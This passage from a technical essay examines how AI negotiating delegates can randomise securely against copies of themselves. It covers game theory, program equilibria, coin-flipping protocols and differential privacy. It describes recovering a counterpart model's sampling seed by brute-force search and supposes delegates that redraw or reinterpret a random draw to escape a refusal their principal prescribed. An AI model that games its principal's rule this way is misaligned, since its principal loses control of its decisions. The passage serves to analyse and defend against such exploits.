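| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1% | 11.1% | 8.9% to 13.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 13.7% | 10.1% to 17.3% |

Nemotron did so badly without the tool because, as Column, it nearly always chose the action listed first. At k = 8, when the prompt listed Left first, it chose Left about nine times in ten, so an opponent playing Top earned about 7.3 times the base prize. In equilibrium, the opponent's expected winnings would have been less than 1.9 times the base prize.

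With the tool, an opponent could still make a statistically clear profit of about 4% to 14% against four of the six models. Luna isn't one of the four, but Foster's estimate for Luna is almost the same as for Qwen3.8. Luna's interval is wider because the commercial models gave only a quarter as many replies.

A copy could probably do better than Foster's opponent, which learned from only five replies per version from a commercial model, or twenty from a public-weight one. A copy that can reconstruct the prompt can generate thousands of replies. It would approach what Foster calls an oracle, an opponent that knows the exact odds for every prompt. Foster bounds the oracle's gain with the tool at 6% to 16% against Gemma, 9% to 19% against Nemotron, and 0% to 14% against Haiku. Even Haiku's result, the best, doesn't prove that it is safe from a copy.

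Nemotron's remaining weakness comes from the odds it chose, which a random number generator can't correct. As Column at k = 8, it used the tool in 94% of decisions but still played Left 31% of the time instead of 12.5%.

### What the principal has to specify

Foster recommends that a principal who knows the right odds prescribe them and supply the randomiser. For low offers, the instructions could contain a table listing the probability of accepting each possible demand. The model then only has to identify the demand it has received.

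The principal also needs a rule that binds the delegate to the outcome of the draw. In Foster's experiments, the model's final answer counted even if it didn't match the number drawn. The models almost always followed the draw, but they had no money at stake. A delegate that draws a refusal in a negotiation has a reason to ignore it, since refusing loses its principal the deal.

A delegate can avoid an unwanted result by drawing again. Foster allowed up to four draws per decision, though the models rarely used more than one. If a delegate that should accept 60% of the time keeps drawing until it gets an acceptance, with a limit of four draws, it will accept 97% of the time, and a demand of 80 will earn the proposer 78 on average.

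The delegate could also choose how to read the number after seeing it. "Accept below 0.6" and "accept from 0.4 upwards" both give a probability of 60%. A delegate that picks between them after seeing the number can accept every time, using the first rule for numbers below 0.6 and the second for the rest. Gemma and Nemotron varied between two such rules in the task with stated odds, without visible distortion, but that task gave them no reason to prefer one letter.

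Code around the model closes both gaps if it makes a single draw, applies one fixed rule and sends the acceptance or refusal itself. The model should write only the accompanying message. The principal should then test whole sequences of decisions, because the copies that alternated in matching pennies would have passed any test that only counted how often they chose each side.

Such code can randomise only the decisions the principal listed in advance. The opening bid, the size of each concession and the tone of a refusal still come from the model, so a copy can predict them from its own behaviour.

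## Private seeds or a shared coin: secrecy against coordination

A random number, whether it comes from a randomiser tool or from temperature sampling, protects a delegate only if the counterpart can't compute it. Secrecy also has a drawback, because two delegates that randomise separately can miss an agreement they both want.

### What a copy needs to reproduce a draw

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) lists what a customer needs to recompute a model's output and check that the provider ran it as promised: the weights, the full prompt, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the seed. A copy needs the same things to reproduce its counterpart's draws. It already runs on the right weights, and it probably has the right settings if both principals kept the provider's defaults. It lacks the seed and the part of the prompt that contains the other principal's instructions.

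For anyone who has all of these, sampling involves no chance. Most current software for running models adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total,

z_i + T × g_i

where z_i is the score, T is the temperature and g_i is a random number computed from the seed. (The g_i follow a distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, that gives each token exactly its softmax probability of winning.) Suppose the scores for accepting, making a counter-offer and walking away are again 2, 1 and 0, the temperature is 1, and the seed produces 0.1, 1.6 and −0.3. The totals are 2.1, 2.6 and −0.3, so the delegate makes a counter-offer, and anyone who repeats the sum can see that it will.

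When Karvonen and colleagues recomputed outputs with a shared seed, over 98% of the tokens matched, and rounding explains the mismatches. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the small shifts in token scores on a busy server to how the server groups requests into batches. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds and rounds numbers, and the resulting shift occasionally changes which of two nearly tied tokens is picked.

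This noise gives a delegate a little protection. The checker in *DiFR* reads the real text up to each token, so one mismatch doesn't affect the next comparison. A copy predicting an unsent reply has to generate all of it, so one wrong token changes the text that later tokens depend on. If each token matches with a probability of 98%, independently of the others, the copy gets a 50-token reply exactly right only 36% of the time (0.98^50). But the copy can predict an acceptance without getting the wording right, and a provider can remove most of the noise by making results independent of the batch size, as Thinking Machines describes.

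### How a short seed fails

A 32-bit seed has 2^32 possible values, about 4.3 billion, and a computer can try them all. A counterpart that knows the prompt runs the model once over the messages it has received to get the probability of every token. It then checks whether each seed would have produced those tokens. A token with a probability of one half eliminates about half of the wrong seeds, and one with a probability of one eighth eliminates about seven in eight.

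The usual measure of how much messages reveal about a seed is surprise. A token of probability p carries −log₂ p bits, and after messages with S bits in total, about 2^(32 − S) wrong seeds are left. That is one wrong seed on average at 32 bits, and about a one-in-a-thousand chance of any wrong seed at 42 bits. In *Steganography Without Modification* (2026), a search of this kind recovered random 32-bit seeds in 84.5% of trials from known prompts and at most 500 tokens of text.

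In a negotiation, the counterpart doesn't know the private instructions, so it has to test every seed with every guess at those instructions. With a thousand guesses, it needs about ten more bits of surprise in the delegate's text to identify the right seed. The guesses also have to be close to the real wording, because different wording changes the probabilities, and then even the right seed fails to reproduce some tokens. But only the right instructions combined with the right seed reproduce everything the delegate wrote, so a successful search would reveal the principal's price limit as well as the secret draw.

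Simple code that makes the delegate's acceptance decisions is an easier target because its random draws don't depend on any wording. Suppose the code accepts demands of 80 with a probability of 60%. Each decision gives an average of 0.97 bits of information, so 42 decisions give about 41 bits. Someone who watches 42 such sales can therefore find a 32-bit seed and predict every later decision. They need to know the 60% probability, but proposers must know it anyway for the rule to deter greedy demands.

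A longer seed makes the search impractical. At a billion seeds per second, one machine can try all 32-bit seeds in about four seconds but would need 585 years for 64-bit seeds, and no feasible number of machines could search all 128-bit seeds. The seed must also be hard to guess. If the software sets it from the clock, in milliseconds, an opponent who knows the hour has only 3.6 million values to try. Some generators have such a simple structure that an opponent can work out their internal state from their output without trying any seeds, so the generator should be cryptographic.

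A hardware random number generator measures a physical process for every draw, so it has no seed to search for, and its past output doesn't help anyone predict the next number. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (2026) reports that feeding a model's sampler from a quantum device added only 0.6% to the median response time.

### Who can see the numbers

Two copies might also start from the same seed by accident, for example because both principals kept the default in the same software. Each delegate can then work out its counterpart's draw from its own. In the shipment audit, the supplier's delegate draws 0.37 and can tell that the buyer's delegate also drew 0.37 and will audit the first shipment. The supplier's delegate therefore pads the second shipment and earns 10. This works only if both tools have made the same number of draws, which the supplier's delegate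 can check against earlier audits.

A principal that runs the delegate on its own machine can keep the draws secret. On a commercial service, the provider computes the draws and can also read both delegates' instructions if both principals are its customers. A secret seed does not protect against the provider, so the principal has to trust it not to pass anything on. A marketplace that hosts the negotiation normally sees only the messages, but if it also supplies the randomiser tool, it sees every draw. If it earns a commission on each completed sale, it would also profit from numbers that lead to acceptance.

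Checking the provider with the method in *DiFR* requires the seed, and anyone who has the seed can reproduce the draws. A principal that wants both secrecy and a check should therefore have the provider give the seed to it alone, after the negotiation, and use a new seed for the next one.

### Two contract forms and a public coin

Suppose the two delegates have agreed on a price and only need to choose a contract form. The buyer would rather use her own lawyers' form and the seller would rather use his, but both prefer either form to no contract. Each delegate names a form at the same time, and they sign only if the names match. Economists call this game the battle of the sexes. The payoffs, with the buyer's first, are:

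| | Seller's delegate names buyer's form | Seller's delegate names seller's form |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's delegate names buyer's form | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Buyer's delegate names seller's form | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If the seller's delegate insists on the seller's form with probability q, the buyer's delegate expects 2(1 − q) from insisting on the buyer's form and q from giving way. These are equal at q = 2/3. The same calculation applies to the other side, so in the mixed equilibrium each delegate insists with probability 2/3. The delegates then name different forms five times in nine, and each side gets 2/3 on average.

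Copies might do slightly better by ignoring the equilibrium and choosing the odds that are best for both. If each insists with probability x, each side expects 3x(1 − x), which is at most 0.75. With a public coin, both name the buyer's form on heads and the seller's on tails, so they always match and each side expects 1.5. Always using the buyer's form would also guarantee a match, but the seller would get 1 every time.

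This game is the first example of a *correlated equilibrium* in Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*. Chance picks a combination of moves and suggests to each player its own part. The combination is in equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from its suggestion while the others follow theirs. If p_jk is the probability that chance suggests move j to a player and k to its opponent, and u_jk is the player's payoff from those moves, then for every suggested j and every alternative m

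Σ_k p_jk (u_jk − u_mk) ≥ 0

When the coin picks the buyer's form, the seller's delegate accepts it, because it gets 1 by accepting and 0 by insisting on the other form. But a coin can't make players act against their interests. Aumann notes that in a prisoner's dilemma, a coin could decide which player exploits the other, but the player chosen as victim would do better by refusing.

Sometimes the best arrangement lets each side see only part of the shared draw. Aumann's example is the game of chicken, in which two delegates each choose to hold firm or yield. If both yield, each gets 6. If only one yields, it gets 2 and the other gets 7. If both hold firm, both get 0. When the delegates randomize privately, each gets 4⅔ on average in equilibrium, compared with 4.5 when a public coin decides who yields.

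A mediator can raise this to 5. It chooses with equal probability among "both yield", "only the buyer's delegate yields" and "only the seller's delegate yields", and tells each delegate only its own part. If a delegate is told to yield, its counterpart is equally likely to yield or hold firm, so its expected payoff is 4 from yielding and 3.5 from holding firm. If it is told to hold firm, its counterpart will yield, so it gets 7 from holding firm and would get 6 from yielding. But a copy that could see the mediator's draw would hold firm whenever both were supposed to yield, and the arrangement would fail.

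Forges and Ray's *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’* (2024) reviews the 1974 paper in which Aumann first developed these ideas. Aumann's paper defines private randomness through *secret events*, which one player can observe and are independent of everything the other players know, even if those players pool their information. Forges and Ray note that in two-player zero-sum games, shared randomness never gives both players more than private mixing does. They add that in laboratory experiments the vast majority of people follow a mediator's recommendations.

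Agents can't reliably replace a shared coin by talking to each other. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), two GPT-4o agents played repeated rounds of the battle of the sexes. Without communication, they almost never matched at first but reached moderate coordination over the rounds. When they could exchange messages, they improved only slightly and coordinated less well overall. Newer models than GPT-4o may well do better, but agents that both argue for their preferred option still need some way to settle the argument.

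### When copies have to act differently

Unlike naming the same contract form, some tasks require the copies to choose differently. Suppose one of two copies must draft the contract and the other must review it. If they have the same information and choose without randomness, they always pick the same role and can't start. If each makes a private draw and drafts with probability p, they pick different roles with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals one half. At that value, if they can try again after a clash, they need two attempts on average, and the chance of ten clashes in a row is less than one in a thousand.

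A shared number used in the same way would be useless here, because both copies would always draw the same role. Temperature sampling may not be much better. When the prize was largest and they had no randomiser tool, Foster's models chose moves very consistently. Copies that chose roles as consistently would succeed at most one time in ten.

Delegates in a negotiation can usually decide who drafts without private randomness, because one works for the buyer and the other for the seller. They can use a fixed rule, such as "the buyer's delegate drafts," or make the choice fair by flipping a shared coin, with the buyer's delegate drafting on heads and the seller's on tails. Copies need private draws when they have no such difference to refer to.

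Douglas Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma is a case with 20 players. An eccentric trillionaire promises a billion dollars to the sender if exactly one of them sends a telegram by noon the next day, and forbids them to cooperate. If they all reason alike and don't randomise, either all of them send one or nobody does. If each sends a telegram with probability p, the chance that exactly one arrives is

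20 p (1 − p)^19

The chance that exactly one player sends a telegram is highest when each sends with probability p = 1/20, where it equals 0.95^19, or about 38%. Nobody sends one 36% of the time, and two or more players do 26% of the time. Each player's expected winnings are about $19 million. A public lottery to choose the sender would always succeed and give each player an expected $50 million, so even the best private randomness loses more than 60% of the available money on average.

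The 20 players agree on a policy of sending a telegram with probability 1/20, but they draw independently. A copy can therefore expect its counterpart to choose the same policy even if it can't predict the counterpart's move. Unpredictable reasoning can undermine this agreement. If sampling noise leads one of the 20 copies to conclude that it should send a telegram with certainty, the chance of success is still 38%, which is the chance that the other 19 all stay silent. If two copies reach that conclusion, success is impossible.

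A principal can reduce this risk by randomising only the move and either fixing the policy in code or having the model choose it at a low temperature. People have no such option, and in a related lottery run by *Scientific American*, many readers submitted astronomically large numbers of entries even though every additional entry reduced the prize.

### Programs that simulate each other

In the trust game, only Alice could simulate. When two copies simulate each other, each simulation may start another, and the process might never end. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study this problem as a game between programs. Each player submits a program that can run the other players' programs before it chooses a move. An equilibrium in this game is called a *program equilibrium*.

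A program could cooperate only with exact duplicates of itself, but then any small difference, such as two delegates' different private instructions, would prevent cooperation. Oesterheld's earlier program is more tolerant of differences. With a small probability ε it cooperates at once. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies its move. If both players submit this program, each simulation may start another, but the chain has a probability ε of stopping at each step. With ε at 5%, it stops after 19 simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies it, so both players cooperate. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates only 5% of the time.

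Private randomness creates a loophole here. In one of the paper's games, a sender has $3 and can keep it or send it. The money doubles to $6 if sent, and the receiver either keeps all of it or returns $4. Suppose the sender's program runs the receiver's program once and sends the money if the simulated receiver is fair. The simulation makes a fresh draw, which doesn't show what the receiver will draw in the real game. A receiver that is greedy with probability q therefore expects

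(1 − q)(2 + 4q)

If the sender simulates the receiver once and sends the money only if the simulated receiver is fair, a receiver that is greedy with probability q has an expected payoff of (1 − q)(2 + 4q). This is 2 for a receiver that is always fair, but 2.25 for one that is greedy a quarter of the time. Cooper and colleagues remove this incentive to be greedy by having the sender simulate twice, with independent random numbers, and send the money only if the receiver is fair both times. The receiver's expected payoff is then (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is highest when it is always fair.

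With three players, if every program simulates both of the others unless it stops, the number of simulations nearly doubles at each step. With ε at 5%, the process has at most about a 5% chance of ever finishing. Cooper and colleagues' programs instead draw the number of steps in advance and give each simulated program a shortened sequence of random numbers, so that it stops earlier. The result resembles a repeated game in which the programs can see earlier rounds and punish anyone who defected.

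If all the programs read the same public random sequence, they can sustain any average payoffs possible in the game that give each player more than the others could force it down to. In this version, the other programs can see in simulation when a program consults its private random numbers, and they can punish it for that alone. If the programs have only private sequences, they cannot sustain some cooperative outcomes.

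In the paper's example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects runs off with 14, and the cooperators get nothing (if all three defect, only the first two get away with any gold). If two pirates hire lawyers, the lawyers enforce a fair split and everyone gets 9. With shared randomness, if one pirate defects, the other two discover it together and both hire lawyers. The defector then gets 9 instead of 10, so nobody defects.

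Now suppose the randomness is private and the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4. The other two simulate it with their own random numbers, so each discovers a defection with probability 3/4, independently of the other and of what the first pirate really does. Both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time. One lawyer can't stop a defector, so the first pirate earns

9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × (1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × 14) = 10.75

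which is more than the 10 from cooperating. The other possible punishment, in which both defect as well, leaves the first pirate with about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that no programs that rely on simulation can keep all three pirates cooperating without shared randomness, apart from programs that punish by refusing to finish.

The pirates can carry out the punishment only if two of them act at the same moment. Private randomness is enough when each player's move changes everyone's payoff by a fixed amount whatever the others do, because each punisher can then do its share of the damage alone. A two-sided negotiation has only one possible punisher, so timing is less of a problem, although the sender and receiver example shows that private draws can still cause trouble.

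### A coin that neither side controls

Two delegates may want a shared coin without having anyone they both trust to toss it. Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, solved this problem for a divorced couple in different cities who have to decide who gets the car. Laur (2008), in *A Crash Course to Coin Flipping*, gives a simpler modern version, which the delegates could use to choose a contract form:

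1. The buyer's delegate picks 0 or 1 at random and sends a *commitment* to it, a locked message that the seller's delegate can't read and the buyer's delegate can't change.
2. The seller's delegate picks 0 or 1 at random and sends it openly.
3. The buyer's delegate unlocks its commitment.
4. They use the buyer's form if the two numbers are equal and the seller's form if they differ.

The two outcomes are equally likely as long as one of the numbers is drawn uniformly at random, because the other side has to choose its number without knowing that one. But the copies shouldn't let the model pick the numbers. If both have the same habit of answering 1, the numbers always match and the buyer's form always wins.

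Blum's own lock works because the prime factors of a large number are hard to find. Bob multiplies two secret primes and publishes the product n. Alice picks a number, squares it, and sends the remainder after dividing by n. If n is 21 and she picks 2, she sends 4. The squares of 5, 16 and 19 also leave a remainder of 4, and a standard calculation separates 2 and 19 from 5 and 16. Bob has to guess which pair contains Alice's number, because all four numbers fit what she sent. She then reveals the 2. She could cheat only if she also knew a number from the other pair. That would give her a factor of n (here 5 − 2 = 3), which she can't find when n is large enough. Blum proposed 160 digits, which is too short today.

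Laur points out that the guarantee assumes nobody quits early. The buyer's delegate learns the result as soon as it receives the seller's number, and it could then pretend the connection failed. Blum therefore has both parties sign their messages, so that a judge can force them to finish. The loser has good reason to quit in the car example, but with the contract forms it gets 1 by finishing and 0 by walking away, so it quits only if it expects another toss. The delegates can prevent that by agreeing in advance that whoever quits loses the toss.

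Blum's protocol can also produce a random draw that stays private at first and that its owner can prove later. Before Alice reveals her number, she knows whether Bob guessed right and he doesn't. Repeating this gives her a string of random bits that she didn't choose and Bob can't see. A buyer's delegate could use such bits to decide whether to accept a greedy demand, then reveal them after the talks. The seller's delegate could then check that the decision followed the announced odds and that the buyer's delegate didn't redraw until it got a favorable result. This check would expose a principal who announces refusals and secretly accepts everything. Because it comes only after the deal, it matters mainly to principals who expect to bargain again.

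Delegates should share a draw when both sides prefer every possible result to a mismatch, as with contract forms or delivery dates. When the other side could gain by predicting the draw, as with audits, passwords and the acceptance of greedy demands, they should keep it private at least until they have acted on it. A delegate that needs both shared and private draws should use a separate generator for each. With a single generator, each commitment it opens would reveal some of the generator's output, which could help a counterpart find the seed behind its next refusal.

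## Inferring the principal's limits through the noise

A secret generator keeps a counterpart from knowing a delegate's next move, but once the delegate has moved, the counterpart can use the move to infer the principal's limit. In the bicycle simulation imagined earlier, a buyer's delegate accepted $70 in 20% of runs if its limit was $70, in 45% if it was $85 and in 80% if it was $100. Suppose the seller's delegate asks $70 and the real buyer's delegate refuses. Nobody could have foreseen that random draw, but the refusal is still evidence that the limit is $70 rather than $100, because a refusal had an 80% chance with the lower limit and only a 20% chance with the higher one.

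Bayes' rule turns this into numbers:

P(limit | move) = P(move | limit) × P(limit) / Σ P(move | l) × P(l)

where the sum runs over every possible limit l. If all three limits seemed equally likely before the refusal, the seller's delegate now gives the $70 limit a probability of 52%, the $85 limit 35% and the $100 limit 13%.

Negotiation software used this method long before language models. *Unanimously acceptable agreements for negotiation teams in unpredictable domains* (2016) describes a 1998 study by Zeng and Sycara in which a buyer tries to learn a seller's reservation price by Bayesian updating. Such a buyer has to assume, or learn from records, how sellers with different limits behave. A copy can compute it. It writes a guessed limit into a guessed set of instructions, runs the model over the conversation that actually took place, and reads off the probability of each token that the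 counterpart wrote. The product of these is the probability of the whole message under that limit. (If the service hides token probabilities, the copy can estimate the odds of each move from repeated runs.)

A delegate's wording is evidence of its limit, as is the price it offers. If a delegate with a $70 limit is three times as likely to say "that's a bit steep for me" as one with a $100 limit, hearing that phrase triples the odds of the lower limit against the higher one. Today's models make poor use of what they learn about a counterpart, but a short program running alongside the model can do this arithmetic.

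### Two weak clues

In the 100/60 sale, the buyer's value is 100 or 60 with equal probability, and the seller's delegate asks 60 unless it believes the value is more than 60% likely to be 100. Suppose the buyer's delegate adds enough noise to its behaviour that each message indicates the true value only 60% of the time.

Bayes' rule is simplest here in odds form. A message that points to "high" is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely from a high-value buyer as from a low-value one, so it multiplies the odds of a high value by 1.5. One such message takes the odds from 1 to 1.5, or a probability of exactly 60%. The seller's delegate still has no reason to raise its price, and the high-value buyer keeps his 40. A second message pointing to "high" takes the odds to 2.25, or 69%. A price of 100 now earns 69 on average instead of 60, so the delegate asks 100.

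The high-value buyer's messages won't always point to "high", and those that point to "low" cancel some of the others. Over a longer conversation, however, the true direction wins. This is the share of high-value buyers who end up facing a price of 100:

| Messages | High-value buyers charged 100 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 36% |
| 4 | 48% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 20 | 76% |
| 50 | 90% |

### Offers that scatter around a mean

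Prices carry more detail than a two-way clue. Suppose a high-value buyer's offers average 50 and a low-value buyer's average 40, and in both cases the delegate adds random noise with a standard deviation of 10. A copy knows both averages. It does best to take the mean of the offers it has seen and guess "high" if this is above 45. With n offers and a standard deviation of σ, it is right with probability

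Φ(√n × 10 / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. With σ at 10, the copy names the type correctly 69% of the time after one offer, 84% after four and 93% after nine. Independent noise averages out, so the offers have to scatter three times as widely to hide the same difference over nine offers as over one.

The noise needs a standard deviation of about 59 to hold the copy to 60% after nine offers. With that much noise, one in five offers from a high-value buyer is above 100, which is more than the item is worth to him, and one in five is below zero.

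Even then, 60% is only an average over all possible sequences of offers, and some sequences reveal much more. At a standard deviation of 59, about 29% of high-value buyers happen to make nine offers that raise the seller's belief above 60%, and they pay 100. At a standard deviation of 10, a single offer can raise the belief that far. Each offer x multiplies the odds of a high value by exp((x − 45)/10), so an offer of 65 raises the belief from 50% to 88%. About one high-value buyer in fifteen would open at 65 or more.

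The accumulation depends on fresh noise for each offer. If the buyer's delegate draws one random amount at the start and adds it to every offer, a copy learns no more from nine offers than from one, and it stays at 69%. This works only if the rest of the delegate's behaviour doesn't depend on its type. If high-value buyers also concede faster, the copy can subtract each offer from the next to remove the constant, then look for the type in the concessions that remain.

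### Hiding a type without randomness

The simplest way for the high-value buyer to stay hidden in the 100/60 sale is pooling, where his delegate bargains exactly as it would if he valued the item at 60. However many messages the seller's copy reads, it still puts a 50% chance on each value, so it asks 60. This protection doesn't depend on keeping a seed secret.

A buyer whose delegate pools gives up whatever he could have gained by acting on his type. Suppose the seller could add a warranty that costs her 5 and is worth 25 to a high-value buyer but nothing to a low-value one. Asking about the warranty would reveal that the buyer is high-value, so a delegate that pools never asks. Its principal keeps his 40, but the warranty's surplus of 20 is lost.

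Chen, Sheffet and Vadhan study this kind of choice in *Privacy Games* (2014). In their example, a car insurer offers a client a coupon for either an eyewear shop or a car race. Clients with bad eyesight prefer the eyewear coupon and fast drivers prefer the race coupon, and the insurer will raise the premium once it knows the client's type. A client who takes the coupon they prefer reveals their type. Clients can instead choose the same coupon whatever their type, or choose partly at random.

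Whether the client randomises depends on how the loss of privacy costs money. If the client's payment depends smoothly on what the insurer believes, through a symmetric formula known as a proper scoring rule, both types randomise. If the insurer guesses the type and collects a fixed amount when it is right, at least one type plays deterministically. If the insurer can also decline to guess, both types randomise again, but only for very specific values of the coupons and payments.

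In a further variant, clients value the coupon by different amounts, which the insurer doesn't know. Clients who value it above some threshold ask for the coupon they want, and the rest ask for the other one. Each client's choice looks random to the insurer, even though no client randomizes. A delegate's instructions can have the same effect. If its behaviour also depends on a deadline or a rival offer that the counterpart doesn't know about, the counterpart can't attribute every firm offer to a low limit, and a copy has to guess all of these details together.

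### Imitating a low-value buyer some of the time

Pooling leaves the counterpart with its prior belief, so it fails when that belief is bad for the buyer. Suppose 70% of buyers value the item at 100 and the rest value it at 60. A seller's delegate that learns nothing about the buyer earns 70 on average by asking 100 and 60 by asking 60, so it asks 100. The high-value buyer gains nothing, and the low-value buyer doesn't trade.

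Here a mixed strategy can do better. Low-value buyers always send a message that means "low", and high-value buyers send the same message with probability m and otherwise admit to being high. After a "low" message, the seller's delegate believes that the value is high with probability

0.7m / (0.3 + 0.7m)

which is no more than 60% as long as m is at most 9/14, or about 64%.

| High-value buyers who imitate | Belief in "high" after a "low" message | Price after a "low" message | High-value buyer's average gain | Seller's average earnings |
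|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0% | 60 | 0.0 | 88.0 |
| 50% | 53.8% | 60 | 20.0 | 74.0 |
| 64% | 59.9% | 60 | 25.6 | 70.1 |
| 70% | 62.0% | 100 | 0.0 | 70.0 |
| 100% | 70.0% | 100 | 0.0 | 70.0 |

At 64%, every buyer trades. High-value buyers who admit their type pay 100, and everyone else pays 60. The seller earns almost exactly what she would have earned without any information, so nearly all of the gain from bringing low-value buyers back into the market goes to high-value buyers.

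The logic comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), which gives the example of a prosecutor facing a judge. The judge initially believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts if guilt seems at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. An incriminating result then means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough to convict, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants despite knowing exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation. In the sale, low-value buyers correspond to the guilty, and as many high-value buyers as possible are grouped with them without changing the seller's decision.

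Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, apply the same reasoning to whole markets. They show that information about buyers can lead to any division of the available gains in which buyers do no worse than by not trading and the seller earns at least as much as she would from the best single price. Buyers gain most when each low-price group includes just enough high-value buyers to leave the seller indifferent between the low price and a higher one. In the sale, the seller still earns 70 and buyers gain 18 on average, out of a total of 88.

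This works only if the draw is secret. A seller's delegate with the seed would know whether a high-value buyer was going to imitate a low-value one. If the draw is "imitate", a "low" message carries no information, so the belief stays at 70% and the delegate asks 100. If the draw is "admit", only a low-value buyer sends the message, so the delegate asks 60. The high-value buyer therefore never gets the lower price. Plain noise on a series of offers protected the buyer's type only weakly. Private randomness protects it better here because the buyer's delegate uses the draw to decide whether to reveal the type at all.

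### Sticking to 64%

A high-value buyer who draws "admit" would gain 40 by imitating a low-value buyer anyway. If the seller expects high-value buyers to do this, she ignores the "low" message and asks 100. Kamenica and Gentzkow avoid this problem by assuming that the prosecutor reports every result. They list settings where the assumption is reasonable, such as where the law requires disclosure or a school has published its grading policy. They also prove that a sender who can commit gains at least as much as in any other communication game between the same two parties.

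A copy can make the commitment more credible. Ordinarily, a seller has to trust the buyer's claim that the rate is 64%. If both sides run the system that contains the rule, the seller's delegate can enter a value of 100 and count how often the system imitates. About 250 runs are enough to separate 64% from 70% by two standard errors. This buyer benefits from having its rule known exactly, as did the responder who refused low offers with a known probability.

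But the test shows only what the system does with a value of 100, and a principal can enter 60 instead. Bergemann and colleagues note the same difficulty in a footnote. An internet company that wanted to help consumers would have to assign people with the same valuation to different price groups at random, and people who know their valuations would still want to misreport them. A marketplace could at least check the totals, since three in four buyers in this sale should send the "low" message and something is wrong if nearly all do.

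A principal can also escape its commitment by secretly repeating the random draw. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, consider a sender who publicly commits to one experiment, can then privately run more, and shows the receiver only some of the results. If the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra experiments the sender can run, and the sender would gain from selecting which results to show, no equilibrium gives the sender the full commitment payoff. A principal who can restart its delegate until the draw comes up "imitate" is in much the same position.

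*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) finds that a sender can sometimes get the full payoff without commitment, because the receiver takes into account that the sender chooses strategically what to disclose. This requires that the sender get its worst possible outcome if it discloses nothing. In this sale, silence does lead to the high price, but the sender in that model discloses the outcomes of experiments, while a buyer's delegate mostly makes claims that nobody can check.

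Imitating 64% of the time is also fragile. If the seller's delegate believes that 71% of buyers are high-value instead of 70%, it puts the chance of a high-value buyer at 61% after a "low" message and asks 100 instead of 60. Imitating half the time lowers the high-value buyer's average gain from 25.6 to 20, but the price stays at 60 for any prior up to 75%. Two copies with the same market data may well start from the same prior, but if their instructions describe the market differently, the wider margin is worth the lower gain.

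### A limit on what any observer can learn

The accuracy figures above are averages, and a principal may want a guarantee that covers every possible conversation. *Differential privacy*, a standard from the statistical analysis of personal data, gives one. A randomised procedure M satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two neighbouring inputs x and x′ and any set of outcomes S,

P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ S)

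In statistics, neighbouring inputs are usually two datasets that differ in one person's data. In a negotiation, they can be two possible reservation values, and the outcome is everything the counterpart sees. Chen and colleagues explain that any observer's belief then changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

The 60/40 message in the 100/60 sale is an example of *randomised response*, a survey technique from the 1960s that satisfies the definition. Either message is at most 1.5 times as likely under one value as under the other, so ε is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. When the two values are equally likely, this is the largest ε that is safe for the high-value buyer. As long as the total ε stays at or below 0.41, no conversation can push the seller's belief above 60%.

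Privacy losses from separate releases add up. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of ten analyses, each with an ε of 0.1, for a total of 1. If the buyer's delegate divides 0.41 equally among nine messages, each can have an ε of only 0.045. A message can then indicate the true value at most 51.1% of the time, which makes it almost useless for communicating anything that depends on the type.

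This guarantee is especially useful to a delegate that faces a copy. Because it limits the ratio of probabilities itself, it holds even if the counterpart knows the weights, the code and the amount of noise, as long as the draws stay secret.

Differential privacy isn't always the right goal, though. When 70% of buyers are high-value, the seller still asks 100 even under perfect privacy. The partial imitation that helps these buyers violates differential privacy for every ε, because only high-value buyers ever send the "high" message. It fully reveals some high-value buyers in order to protect the others.

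### Rani's noisy negotiator

*Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026), by a researcher at Apple, applies differential privacy to bargaining. It opens with the example of Alice, whose agent has a budget of $3,000 for health insurance and offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. Encryption could hide the budget from the insurer, but the insurer could still estimate it from the offers. The second increase is 40% of the first, and if later increases shrink at the same rate, the offers level off at about $3,017.

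Rani starts from a buyer whose offers follow a fixed path towards its budget θ:

o_t = o_1 + (θ − o_1) × (t/T)^α

where o_1 is the starting point, t is the round, T is the last round and α sets how quickly the buyer concedes. A copy that knew o_1, T and α could work out θ from one later offer. With three rounds, α at 1 and a starting point of $2,000, for example, an offer of $4,000 in round 2 means a budget of $5,000. In the last round, no calculation is necessary, because the offer equals the budget.

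The protected version adds a random amount to each offer, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation

σ_t = σ_max × (1 − t/T)^β

The noise is greatest at the start and fades at a rate set by β as the parties approach agreement. A final step, which Rani calls the safety critic, replaces any offer above the budget with the budget, and any offer below a set minimum with that minimum.

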